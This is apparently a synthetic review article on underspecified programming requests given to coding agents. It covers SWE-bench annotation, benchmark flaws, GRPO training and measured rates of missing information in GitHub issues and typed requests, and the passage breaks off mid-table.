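# Underspecified Programming Requests and Training Coding Agents to Ask

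## Underspecified requests and how coding agents are tested

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to carry out a user's request. An underspecified request lacks information that an expert would need to produce the intended result without guessing. An agent that receives one can search the code for the missing information, ask the user for it in a clarifying question, or decide for itself and continue.

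Exercise 294 in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises for beginners, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, floating-point numbers and text strings. Given the list [3, 7.5, 5, "pear"], a programmer could return 7.5, the largest number, or 5, the largest integer, or conceivably "pear". Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave the exercise to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly, and each time it wrote a function that returns the largest number. The exercise's tests accept only the largest integer, so every attempt failed.

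The exercise is arguably at fault, since nothing in its description suggests integers. But a user who wanted the integer still gets the wrong function with no sign that it is wrong, because the code runs and asking again produces the same answer. This is an example of semantic collapse, in which repeated samples from a model all behave the same way although the request allows several behaviours. Richter and Papadakis call collapse detrimental when the shared behaviour is not the intended one, which happened on at least a tenth of the MBPP tasks even before they altered the wording.

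### What a request can leave open

In Richter and Papadakis's general definition, $I(d)$ is the set of all programs that are feasible readings of a description $d$. The request is underspecified when $I(d)$ contains several programs that behave differently, including the intended program $P^*$. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead defines information as missing if its absence would prevent an expert from creating a successful solution. "Sort the names" formally allows two orders, but hardly any programmer would need to ask which one to use, so the request is underspecified by the first definition and probably not by the second. The expert definition is the safer guide for someone building an agent, because an agent that asked about every formal alternative would never start writing code.

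A request can fall short in several ways:

| Kind of request | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified (the general term) | An expert would have to guess | "Make the export faster", with no target and no word on what may change |
| Ambiguous | The wording supports more than one reading | "Return the maximum value" of a mixed list |
| Incomplete | A requirement is absent | "Return list with elements incremented", without the amount |
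| Contradictory | Two requirements conflict | "Incremented by 1", above an example that turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5] |

The last two examples come from *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024), which rewrote all 164 problems in a standard set of Python exercises by hand to introduce such defects. Ambiguity was the hardest to introduce, because a vague sentence does not make a request vague if something next to it settles the point. Wu and Fard could change "incremented by 1" to "incremented by a number", but the worked examples still showed 1 becoming 2, so a careful reader could infer the number. To make a question necessary, they often had to add a wrong alternative, as in an instruction to sort an array "descendingly or ascendingly".

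Researchers define "underspecified" and "ambiguous" differently. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use "underspecificity" only for information that the user left out altogether, and treat ambiguity as a related but separate problem. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, makes the goal, the context or the constraints of a task either ambiguous or missing, and compares these six conditions with the fully specified task. The broader usage, which counts ambiguity as a kind of underspecification, loses little in practice, because in both cases the agent has to find out which program the user meant.

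The agent's next move depends more on where the answer can be found. Suppose a user asks for a new date column in an exported file. The request doesn't include a date format, but if every other export in the repository (the project's folder of code) uses the same one, the agent can find it there. The request also leaves open whether the file should include deleted customers. If no code or documentation settles that, only the user knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly distinguish navigational details, such as which files need changing, from informational ones, such as the behaviour the user expected. An agent can find navigational details by searching. Asking for them takes up the user's time and may not get an answer, since someone who reports a bug may not know where the code for it is. A question is answerable if it asks for something missing from the request that the user can supply.

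### How SWE-bench tests a coding agent

Many software agents choose among a few fixed tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that can read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. A coding agent instead writes and runs its own scripts, reads the error messages and tries again. In the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the agent worked inside OpenHands, a framework that gives a model a command line, a file system and an isolated environment for running code. Its instructions were to explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the reported error, edit the source, rerun the script and think about edge cases. The agent stopped when it declared itself finished or reached a limit of 30 turns for most models and 100 for the two most capable.

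This loop is much better at catching crashes than misreadings, because the agent bases its checking script on the same interpretation of the request as its code. For MBPP/294, the script would check that the function returns 7.5, and the check would pass.

An outside standard of correctness is therefore necessary, and much of the research on underspecified requests uses *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories. Each problem is built from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the pull request, the proposed code change that developers used to resolve it. The agent receives the issue's text and the repository, but not the developers' solution, and returns an edit. The edit counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which are run after the agent has finished.

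OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two types of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' change is in place, so they check whether the edit solves the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after that change, so they check whether the edit has broken something unrelated. An edit has to pass both sets. In one case, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The FAIL_TO_PASS test gives the function that input and compares the result with the correct expression, so any sensible repair will pass.

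Other issues omit details that the agent cannot find by reading the code. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that one function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the repaired function to issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will disappear) in one exact wording that includes two version numbers. The developers chose that wording in a later discussion that the agent cannot read, and the user who filed the issue presumably could not have supplied it either. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the problems for defects of this sort. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and also flagged other faults. OpenAI then released 500 of the problems that passed the screening, under the name SWE-bench Verified. Those 500 are useful for studying missing information because reviewers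 judged the original text to be sufficient, so an experimenter who deletes something from it knows what the complete request was.

### How training changes what an agent does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair an input with the kind of response its developers want. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in that response. Developers could teach an agent to ask by pairing incomplete requests with good questions and complete requests with finished code. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes this method and several others with one equation that assigns a weight to each token's contribution to the update. In supervised fine-tuning the weight is always 1, so the model copies a mediocre example as faithfully as an excellent one, and the success of its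 own attempts has no effect on training.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the rollout's final result, which for code usually means whether the tests pass. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek ran the model's solutions to programming-contest problems against predefined test cases and compared its answers to math problems with the known answers. A second reward encouraged the right format for the reasoning and the answer, but the researchers did not otherwise constrain how the model reasoned. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over the course of training. Such rewards are appealing largely because they are easy to compute and hard to dispute. But when only passing the tests counts, a clarifying question increases the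 reward only if the answer leads to code that passes. Developers can change this by adding terms to the reward. For instance, they can subtract an amount for each question, called a question cost, though the same phrase can also refer to the burden that the question puts on the user.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of turning such rewards into updates. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, replaced that second model with an average. The model being trained produces a group of $G$ rollouts for the same request, and each rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

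$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while two further terms in the objective restrain how far the model moves. Take eight rollouts with a binary reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If two of them pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

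With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless question in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. *RePO* (2025) also points out that if all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the learning signal disappears. A model that returned the largest number in all eight attempts at MBPP/294 would score zero each time and learn nothing from that exercise. A larger group makes it more likely, but not certain, that at least one attempt earns a different reward. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for *DeepSeek-R1*.

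### The full, hidden and interactive conditions

Measuring how much missing information lowers an agent's performance, and how much of that loss the agent can recover by asking, requires running the same task with and without the information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this with the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. In the full condition, the agent gets the complete request. In the hidden condition, it gets a reduced version and cannot ask questions. In the interactive condition, it gets the reduced version and can question a simulated user, a second language model that answers from the complete request. All three conditions use the same hidden tests. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of longer tasks, makes the same three-way comparison and gives the agent a tool called ask_user.

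A single number can summarise the comparison:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{interactive} - \text{hidden}}{\text{full} - \text{hidden}}$$

Each term is a success rate. For example, an agent might solve 60% of tasks in the full condition, 40% in the hidden one and 50% in the interactive one. Missing information lowers its success rate by 20 points, asking recovers 10 of those points, and the gap closed is 50%.

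Papers often report a different measure under a similar name. The same invented agent reaches 83% of its full performance (50 divided by 60) and improves on its hidden performance by 25% (50 against 40). The 83% overstates how much asking helps, because the agent would have scored 67% (40 divided by 60) without asking anything. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that Claude models recover 80 to 89%, they mean the share of full performance, although they call it a share of the gap in one summary.

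The gap closed is unreliable when the full and hidden rates are close together, because a point or two of noise then changes it enormously. Even when the gap is large, considerable uncertainty remains. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses the same calculation to measure how much more of an agent's work can be reconstructed from its full terminal output than from its reports. It finds that the output closes 53.0% of a gap of about 41 points, but even with 4,799 test questions, the interval around that estimate runs from 47.6% to 57.8%. A low value also need not mean that an agent is weak. On one of the three sets of tasks in *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of all models on underspecified requests, solving 79.0% within three attempts, and being able to ask did not improve its score.

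The measure also doesn't show whether an agent would have asked without being told to. In their main experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agent that details were missing and required it to ask questions. In a separate test, they gave agents either the complete or the reduced issue at random and let them decide whether to ask. An agent can make two errors in this test: not asking when the request is incomplete (a missed question) and asking when it is complete (a needless question). An agent that never asks has no needless questions, and it is right half the time if half the requests are complete.

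## How often GitHub issues lack needed information

How often an agent should ask depends on how many of the requests it gets are incomplete. For GitHub issues, the main measurement is the screening of SWE-bench that OpenAI commissioned in 2024. The developers who reviewed the problems flagged 38.3% for underspecified text and 61.1% for tests that may reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% for one fault or another. The developers' individual labels support an estimate much lower than 38.3% for the share of issues that lack needed information.

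### What the reviewers judged

Three developers labelled each issue separately. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced engineer who has full access to the code but cannot ask for clarification. They then rated the issue's text and its tests from 0 to 3:

| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution has to do | All possible solutions pass |
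| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but a sensible interpretation exists | Most correct solutions pass, though unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | The task is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

A label of 2 or 3 counted as a flag, but a label of 1, which meant that an expert could sensibly fill the gaps, did not. The review was stricter than ordinary project work in that annotators could not follow links or read the discussion below the issue, because an agent taking the test would see only the main text. They might therefore flag an issue even if a later comment supplied the missing detail.

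The instructions also directed annotators to the developers' pull request before they rated the text. Someone who has seen the solution may find a vague description clearer than it is, or may notice omissions that would not have seemed important beforehand. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

OpenAI uses scikit-learn-14520, the report of the ignored "copy" setting, as its example of an issue text that deserves label 2 and tests that deserve label 3. A developer has to decide whether ignoring the setting is a bug and, if so, whether to make it work, remove it, or keep it and warn people that it does nothing.

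The scikit-learn developers chose to deprecate the "copy" setting with a warning rather than make it work. Their test sets "copy" to True and checks for the message "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence announcing its removal in 0.24. An agent will fail this test if it makes the setting work or words the warning differently. Someone on the project could have told the agent whether to fix the setting or remove it, but not how to word the warning, because the developers hadn't written it yet.

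### How far the annotators agreed

OpenAI gave each issue the most severe of its three labels, so a single 2 was enough to flag it. OpenAI acknowledged that this rule would remove some good problems, but accepted that to be more confident in the rest.

The rule has a large effect. Suppose that each annotator flags an issue with probability $p$, independently of the other two. An issue escapes only if all three pass it, so

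$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.383$$

which gives $p \approx 0.149$. Three annotators who each flagged 15% of the issues would together flag 38%.

Annotators who read the same text are unlikely to judge it independently, and OpenAI's released labels make it possible to check. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automatic quality checks from Zhejiang University, used only the issues on which all three annotators agreed. Its counts show roughly how the labels fell:

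| | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three passed it | 1,049 (61.7%) | about 660 (39%) |
| The annotators split | 589 (34.7%) | about 718 (42%) |
| All three flagged it | 61 (3.6%) | 321 (18.9%) |

The researchers discarded 34 unanimous labels for the text and 148 for the tests, mainly because they thought the annotators had wrongly passed the problem. The table counts all of these as passes, which reproduces OpenAI's totals almost exactly.

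In nine out of ten issues whose text was flagged, at least one annotator found the text good enough. The annotators all flagged the text of the other 61 issues. Chance alone would have produced only about 6 such agreements, so the labels aren't just noise. But the annotators agreed much more often that the tests were at fault.

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured the agreement using Krippendorff's $\alpha$. This statistic is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper reports 0.41 for the tests and, for the issue text, 0.24 in one passage and 0.21 in another. The usual minimum for reliable labels is about 0.67.

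With the counts above, $\alpha$ also gives an estimate of how often a typical annotator flagged the text. It compares the observed disagreement between pairs of annotators, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When three annotators split, two of the three pairs disagree, so $D_o = 0.347 \times 2/3 \approx 0.231$. Given the reported values of $\alpha$, $D_e$ is between 0.29 and 0.30. With two possible labels, $D_e$ is about $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average annotator's flagging rate, and solving for $p$ gives 18 to 19%. The total number of flags at that rate implies that roughly 12 to 14% of the issues had flags from at least two annotators.

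The same labels yield about 4% if a flag requires three annotators, 13% if it requires two, and 38% if it requires one. OpenAI wanted a clean test set, so it made sense to drop anything doubtful. Someone estimating how often an agent will meet an issue that calls for a question should probably start from the majority figure of 13%.

More careful labelling may not narrow this range much. Oliva and colleagues spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and then seven weeks labelling 840 issues from SWE-Gym, a similar collection built from other repositories. Seven researchers put in about 882 hours in total, and their weekly agreement on the issue text stayed between 0.24 and 0.46. They concluded that what counts as well specified is inherently subjective, which seems right because developers applying the rubric are in effect judging how much they would be willing to guess.

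### What the issues leave out

The annotators also had to explain their labels, and Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used these explanations to classify what was missing from 112 issues with a label of 2 or 3. Two of the researchers coded the first 30 issues separately, compared their results and worked through the rest in batches. They found six categories of missing information, and a check of 50 more issues revealed no others.

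| Missing information | What the reader cannot tell | Share of the 112 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | What exactly goes wrong | 65% or 33% |
| Expected behaviour | What should happen instead | 33% or 65% |
| Implementation details | Which approach or constraints to follow | 37% |
| External references | What a linked page or outside library contributes | 15% |
| Reproduction steps | How to trigger the problem | 12% |
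| Version or environment | Which software versions or settings matter | 3% |

The first two rows have two figures because the paper's table and text disagree. The table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but the text twice calls expected behaviour the most frequently missing category, at 65%. The text is probably right, because the paper's later argument relies on that ordering, and in the five sample issues in its appendix, expected behaviour is missing four times and error information three times. But five issues are very little evidence, and anyone who needs the ranking would do better to recount it from the released data.

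The percentages add up to 165, so issues in this group have more than one gap on average. They reflect what annotators complained about, which isn't always what a developer would need. Django issue 11279, for example, requests placeholders in the names of database constraints and indexes. An annotator objected that it mentioned no actual error, and the researchers coded it as lacking error information, although a feature request needn't involve an error. The ban on following links also inflates the count for external references. One annotator could not tell what an Astropy user expected because the explanation was on Stack Overflow, where an agent with web access could have read it.

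In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which of nine types of information the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified contained. Earlier research had identified these types in reports written for human maintainers. Of the 441 issues that were bug reports, only 65 contained every type, even though OpenAI's annotators had accepted all 441. An issue can evidently lack several of these types and still give an expert enough information.

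Research on bug reports written for people treats reproduction steps and expected behaviour as important. To test whether agents need them too, Bruno and colleagues deleted one type of information at a time from the 65 complete reports and ran an agent on the results with three models. The agent did not do significantly worse without reproduction steps or expected behaviour, as long as more direct cues remained. It did significantly worse without the suggested fix, and worst when the researchers also deleted the cues to the bug's location.

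An agent can often write its own reproduction script, which may explain part of the difference. A suggested fix may also show which of several solutions the developers preferred, and they wrote the tests with that solution in mind. So a bug-report form designed for human maintainers may collect the wrong information for an agent doing the repair. How often information is missing also doesn't show how much its absence harms an agent, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured separately.

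### Faults in the text and faults in the tests

OpenAI's percentages imply that at least 31.1% of the problems had both a flagged text and flagged tests (38.3 plus 61.1, minus 68.3), which is at least four in five of the issues with a flagged text. This overlap is unsurprising, because a single gap can produce both faults when the developers' tests enforce a choice that the issue doesn't mention. The scikit-learn warning, for example, is a requirement missing from the text, which also makes the test that checks for it too strict.

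The screening did remove real obstacles. The best score for OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and average scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty. But many faults remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers each reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of them:

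| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests for a pylint issue import a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | The developers fixed three SymPy bugs in one pull request, and the issue describes one |
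| Other faults | 5.1% | |

These are about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5 to 10% of the set was flawed, partly because three people had checked each problem. That check was strict about anything an annotator noticed, but it could not catch a mismatch that all three missed. This seems to have happened often. Most of the 148 unanimous test labels that the Zhejiang researchers discarded were for tests that require an exact error message the issue doesn't contain. Reviewers can easily overlook such a detail until a working solution fails because of it.

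A model can also pass such tests because it has memorized the developers' solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires an edit_only parameter that the issue does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Such a success is not evidence that the issue was complete, and it makes missing information look less harmful than it is.

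In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The agents could search the repository, so they could distinguish missing details that nearby code would supply from those a solver would have to guess. OpenAI's 2024 annotators also had full access to the code in principle, but they were not necessarily experts in it.

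The share of faults that lie in the text depends partly on how the faults are named. In July, OpenAI renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts" and narrow tests "overly strict tests". Under the new names, about a third of the faults from February were in the text and 60% were in the tests. The division is less clear for SWE-bench Pro, where the text can be underspecified or misleading and the tests can be too strict or too lenient. The agents found lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass, in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4%. The engineers also tended to give a task several labels.

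For someone building an agent that asks questions, it matters more whether the user could have supplied the missing detail. The SymPy user who reported one bug had no obvious reason to know that the developers would fix two others in the same pull request, so a clarifying question would do little to resolve that kind of mismatch. *PAIChecker* (2026), a tool that compares issues with their linked pull requests, treats such mismatches as a fault in how the benchmarks are built, since a pull request may do more than fix the linked issue. It flagged 281 of 644 SWE-Gym issues. The automatic labeller built by Oliva and colleagues, which applies OpenAI's criteria, flagged 143 of the same 644, and the two tools flagged only 78 in common.

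### Beyond twelve Python repositories

*SWE-bench* drew on 12 repositories, and *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* warns that so few projects, chosen for their popularity, may not represent real-world work. The issues are also unevenly distributed among those repositories. Of the 1,699 that OpenAI reviewed, only nine came from the plotting library seaborn and one from the web framework Flask.

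Reviews of other projects have found somewhat lower rates. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), pairs of annotators applied OpenAI's guidelines to 2,456 issues from projects in seven other programming languages. According to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, both annotators flagged the text of about 3.5% of these issues, and at least one flagged about 20%. On average, each annotator flagged 12%, compared with 18 or 19% for the Python issues. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) excluded 15.5% of 541 mobile-app issues because of their text and found minor ambiguity in another 27.4%.

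The broadest survey gives a much higher figure. Oliva and colleagues ran their automatic labeller on 6,802 issues from 291 repositories, and it classed 41.5% as underspecified. In their own test, the tool agreed with the majority judgment of OpenAI's annotators on 87.3% of issues. When the Zhejiang researchers later ran it with three newer models, it wrongly flagged 7 to 29% of the well-specified Python issues and 22 to 44% of those in other languages. The 41.5% is therefore probably too high, though it's unclear by how much.

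However, SWE-bench includes an issue only if developers resolved it with a pull request that came with tests. This excludes reports too vague for anyone to act on, so underspecified reports may well be more common among all GitHub issues than in these benchmarks. The people who report bugs in a programming library are also mostly programmers, and they write for maintainers who may never have seen their code. Someone typing a request to an agent that already has the project open has less reason to explain it fully.

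## What developers and clients leave out of their requests

Requests typed to a coding agent contain far less information than GitHub issues do. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 such requests with the 1,229 task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the typed requests, 64.2% contained only a statement of the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark tasks.

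A bare request isn't always underspecified. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command", adapted from a Django issue, states only the problem, but a Django developer would probably know what to build. The 64.2% measures how little people write, so it isn't an estimate of how often an agent would have to guess.

### Opening requests to coding agents

The 718 requests come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a growing collection of sessions that open-source developers recorded and agreed to make public. Kim and colleagues began with 5,851 sessions and kept each session's opening request if it asked for new code or debugging, which left 1,589. They then removed 871, mostly because a tool had written or wrapped the text. Of the removed requests, 523 were plans that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced in its planning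 mode.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted the text of the remaining requests into types of information, and human reviewers found 93.2% of the assignments they checked fully appropriate.

| Type of information | Typed requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: the reason for wanting them | 8.9% | 96.1% |

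These differences probably overstate how much less information an agent has. SWE-bench Pro has a separate list of requirements describing the behaviour its tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged that list into the task description before sorting it. In the typed requests, pasted error output counts as part of the problem statement, so a request with a long, informative error trace can still count as stating only the problem. The typed requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the tersest benchmark in the comparison. The study reasonably excluded Claude Code's plans because people didn't type them, but they made up a third of the 1,589 opening requests and were presumably more detailed.

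Leaving out the desired behaviour seems to matter. Kim and colleagues removed different pieces from benchmark tasks and tested four models on the resulting versions. On bug fixes, the models' solve rate was 8.0 percentage points lower when the report stated only the problem than when it also stated the desired behaviour. Removing the reproduction steps, environment and miscellaneous details from complete reports lowered the rate by only 1.8 points in total.

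Bruno and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant loss from deleting the expected behaviour, as long as more direct cues remained. Those cues can't fully explain the difference, because two of the models Kim and colleagues tested lost about 7 points even when the report kept everything else. The merged requirements may explain more of it. At least 44% of Kim and colleagues' tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where "desired behaviour" can include a specification written to match the tests. A user's own sentence about what should happen would probably help less than such a specification.

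SWE-chat isn't a cross-section of developers either, because its contributors work in public repositories and chose to install a recording tool. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that about 31% of the sessions in its own filtered selection of SWE-chat come from a single repository, entireio/cli, which belongs to the maker of that tool. Kim and colleagues filtered the sessions differently, so their 718 requests may be more or less concentrated.

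### Gaps that lead to a correction

Another approach is to look for the trouble that missing information causes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers exported using another tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 searched these sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates as poorly supported, leaving 16,118 episodes.

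GPT-5.4 also labelled the causes and named an underspecified instruction in 15.4% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Both are reasonable ways to divide up a long list. Failure to follow a clear instruction was more common, at 36.5%.

The 15.4% is a share of visible failures, not of requests. It corresponds to about 2,476 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 12% of sessions contained a detected failure of this kind. That is low compared with the 64.2% of requests that state only the problem. The agent may have found the missing detail in the code or guessed it correctly, or developers may have fixed the result themselves without complaining, which would leave no trace in the conversation. The labels are also uncertain. Two human annotators gave exactly the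 same causes for only 65% of a sample, and GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause of 26.9% of the episodes.

For the same reason, the frequency of corrections is weak evidence about missing requirements. Baumann and colleagues found that users push back in 50% of turns, but that figure includes failure reports and interruptions as well as corrections.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models correctly guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. It studied the prompts developers write when building applications on language models, rather than requests to change code. The models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. When the model or the prompt changed, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to produce worse results, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. An agent may therefore guess a team's preference correctly for months,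 then stop doing so after an upgrade.

Yang and colleagues also found that writing out every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models do not reliably follow all of them. A coding agent that collects a long list of answers from its user could run into the same problem.

### Questions to a chatbot

In *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025) manually examined 433 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in GitHub issues. Two of the researchers labelled the first 100 independently, reached strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, on the same scale as Krippendorff's $\alpha$), and divided the rest between them.

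The researchers found gaps in 441 of the 1,598 prompts, or 27.6%. The rate was 44.6% in conversations linked to open issues and 12.6% in those linked to closed issues. They treat a closed issue as a sign that the conversation was effective, but the difference doesn't show that fuller prompts got issues closed. A hard problem may be both difficult to describe and slow to resolve.

The most common gap by far was missing context, which covers the user's goals, earlier attempts, code, error logs and facts about the project. One developer asked ChatGPT how to make a Python library "suspend-aware" without explaining what the library did or which framework it used, and ChatGPT answered with functions that do not exist. A coding agent could have read the library, and it could fill many of the other gaps the same way. The 27.6% also includes prompts that had confusing grammar or spelling, or that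 introduced a second problem into the same conversation, and these prompts don't necessarily lack information.

*CodeChat*, the largest collection of developer conversations, does not show how often requests are incomplete. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) describes the collection, which contains the 587,568 conversations from WildChat in which the model produced a labelled block of code. WildChat is a set of 3.2 million exchanges with ChatGPT models on a public website. In 81% of the *CodeChat* conversations, the user sent one prompt and never replied. The prompt may have been complete, or the user may have repaired the code by hand or given up.

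Zhong and colleagues examined what users wrote just before a syntax error disappeared. In a random sample of 383 such cases, users pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix in 23.0%, added specific instructions in 16.4%, and gave more context in 7.0%. The cases were chosen for their syntax errors, so the sample shows how people repair broken code and provides little evidence about code that runs but does the wrong thing.

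They also labelled the reasons for follow-up prompts in 383 conversations about automating business tools, the topic with the longest exchanges. The most common sequence of three reasons, at 16.0% of all sequences, was switching to a different use case three times in a row. A user who moves on to a new task hasn't left a requirement out of the previous one, so conversation length is a poor measure of how incomplete the first request was.

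### When clients supply the rest

People who commission whole programs usually settle the details in conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied exchanges between clients and freelancers on the job platform Upwork while building a benchmark of 100 software projects. They considered only jobs with at least $4,000 in total payments, eight milestones and 20 messages.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the requirements in each job's initial request and conversation. The researchers then recorded when each requirement first became explicit, as a fraction of the time between the first and last visible messages. They merged repetitions and left out scheduling, payments and freelancer proposals that the client had not confirmed. In conversations where requirements surfaced after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of those later requirements appeared in the first quarter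 of that time, compared with the 25% expected if they had surfaced at a steady rate.

This average gives every conversation equal weight, so a project with one late requirement counts as much as a project with twenty. It also doesn't measure how often initial requests are incomplete, because it excludes conversations without later requirements and the researchers chose jobs that had involved plenty of discussion.

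The result gives some support to asking questions early, but coding may already have started during the first quarter of a conversation. In a year-long conversation, that quarter lasts three months, and the client may have been reacting to a working version by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that message times do not show when implementation began or whether the client remained available afterwards. The times also do not show whether the freelancer asked for a requirement or the client volunteered it. On average, nearly a third of the later requirements came up after the first quarter, and the client may not have known some of them at the start.

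### A short prompt and what it leaves open

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) gives a realistic example of a short prompt. A developer pastes an unfinished JavaScript function called fetchUserData, followed by a line that calls it for user 1 and stores the result, and writes nothing else. The function's body contains a comment, "TODO: fetch user data from API", and a line that returns the data.

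If an agent received this prompt with the project open, it could sort the open points roughly as follows:

| What the prompt leaves open | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether to explain the code or complete it | Convention: a TODO in an unfinished function calls for code |
| Which API to contact, and how to log in | The repository's settings and existing calls; the user, if it has none |
| Whether to use JavaScript's built-in fetch or a library | The repository's list of dependencies and similar functions |
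| How the calling line receives the data | Convention: network calls return a promise, so the calling line has to wait for the result |
| Which details about the user to return | The repository, if other code already reads them; otherwise the user |
| Whether a failed call raises an error or returns one | The repository's other API functions; otherwise convention, which favours raising an error |
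| Whether people using the application should see old data or a message after a failure | The user, unless the project documents a policy |

In an established project, the agent will probably need to ask the user only about the last point. In a new one, it might also have to ask about the API and the details to return.

Darji and Lutellier's assistant, which has no repository to search, asked which data the function should return and what should happen if the call fails. The user answered only the first question, requesting a name, email address and ID. Both questions were reasonable, but neither covered the address the function should call, and nobody had told the assistant what it was. The assistant therefore wrote code that contacts a placeholder, api.example.com, and the code cannot work without the real address. The new function also returns a promise, so the developer's original calling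 line would no longer receive the data directly.

### Why the rates differ

The published percentages count different things:

| Study | Items judged | Judge | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 718 opening requests to agents | GPT-5.4 | The request states only the problem | 64.2% |
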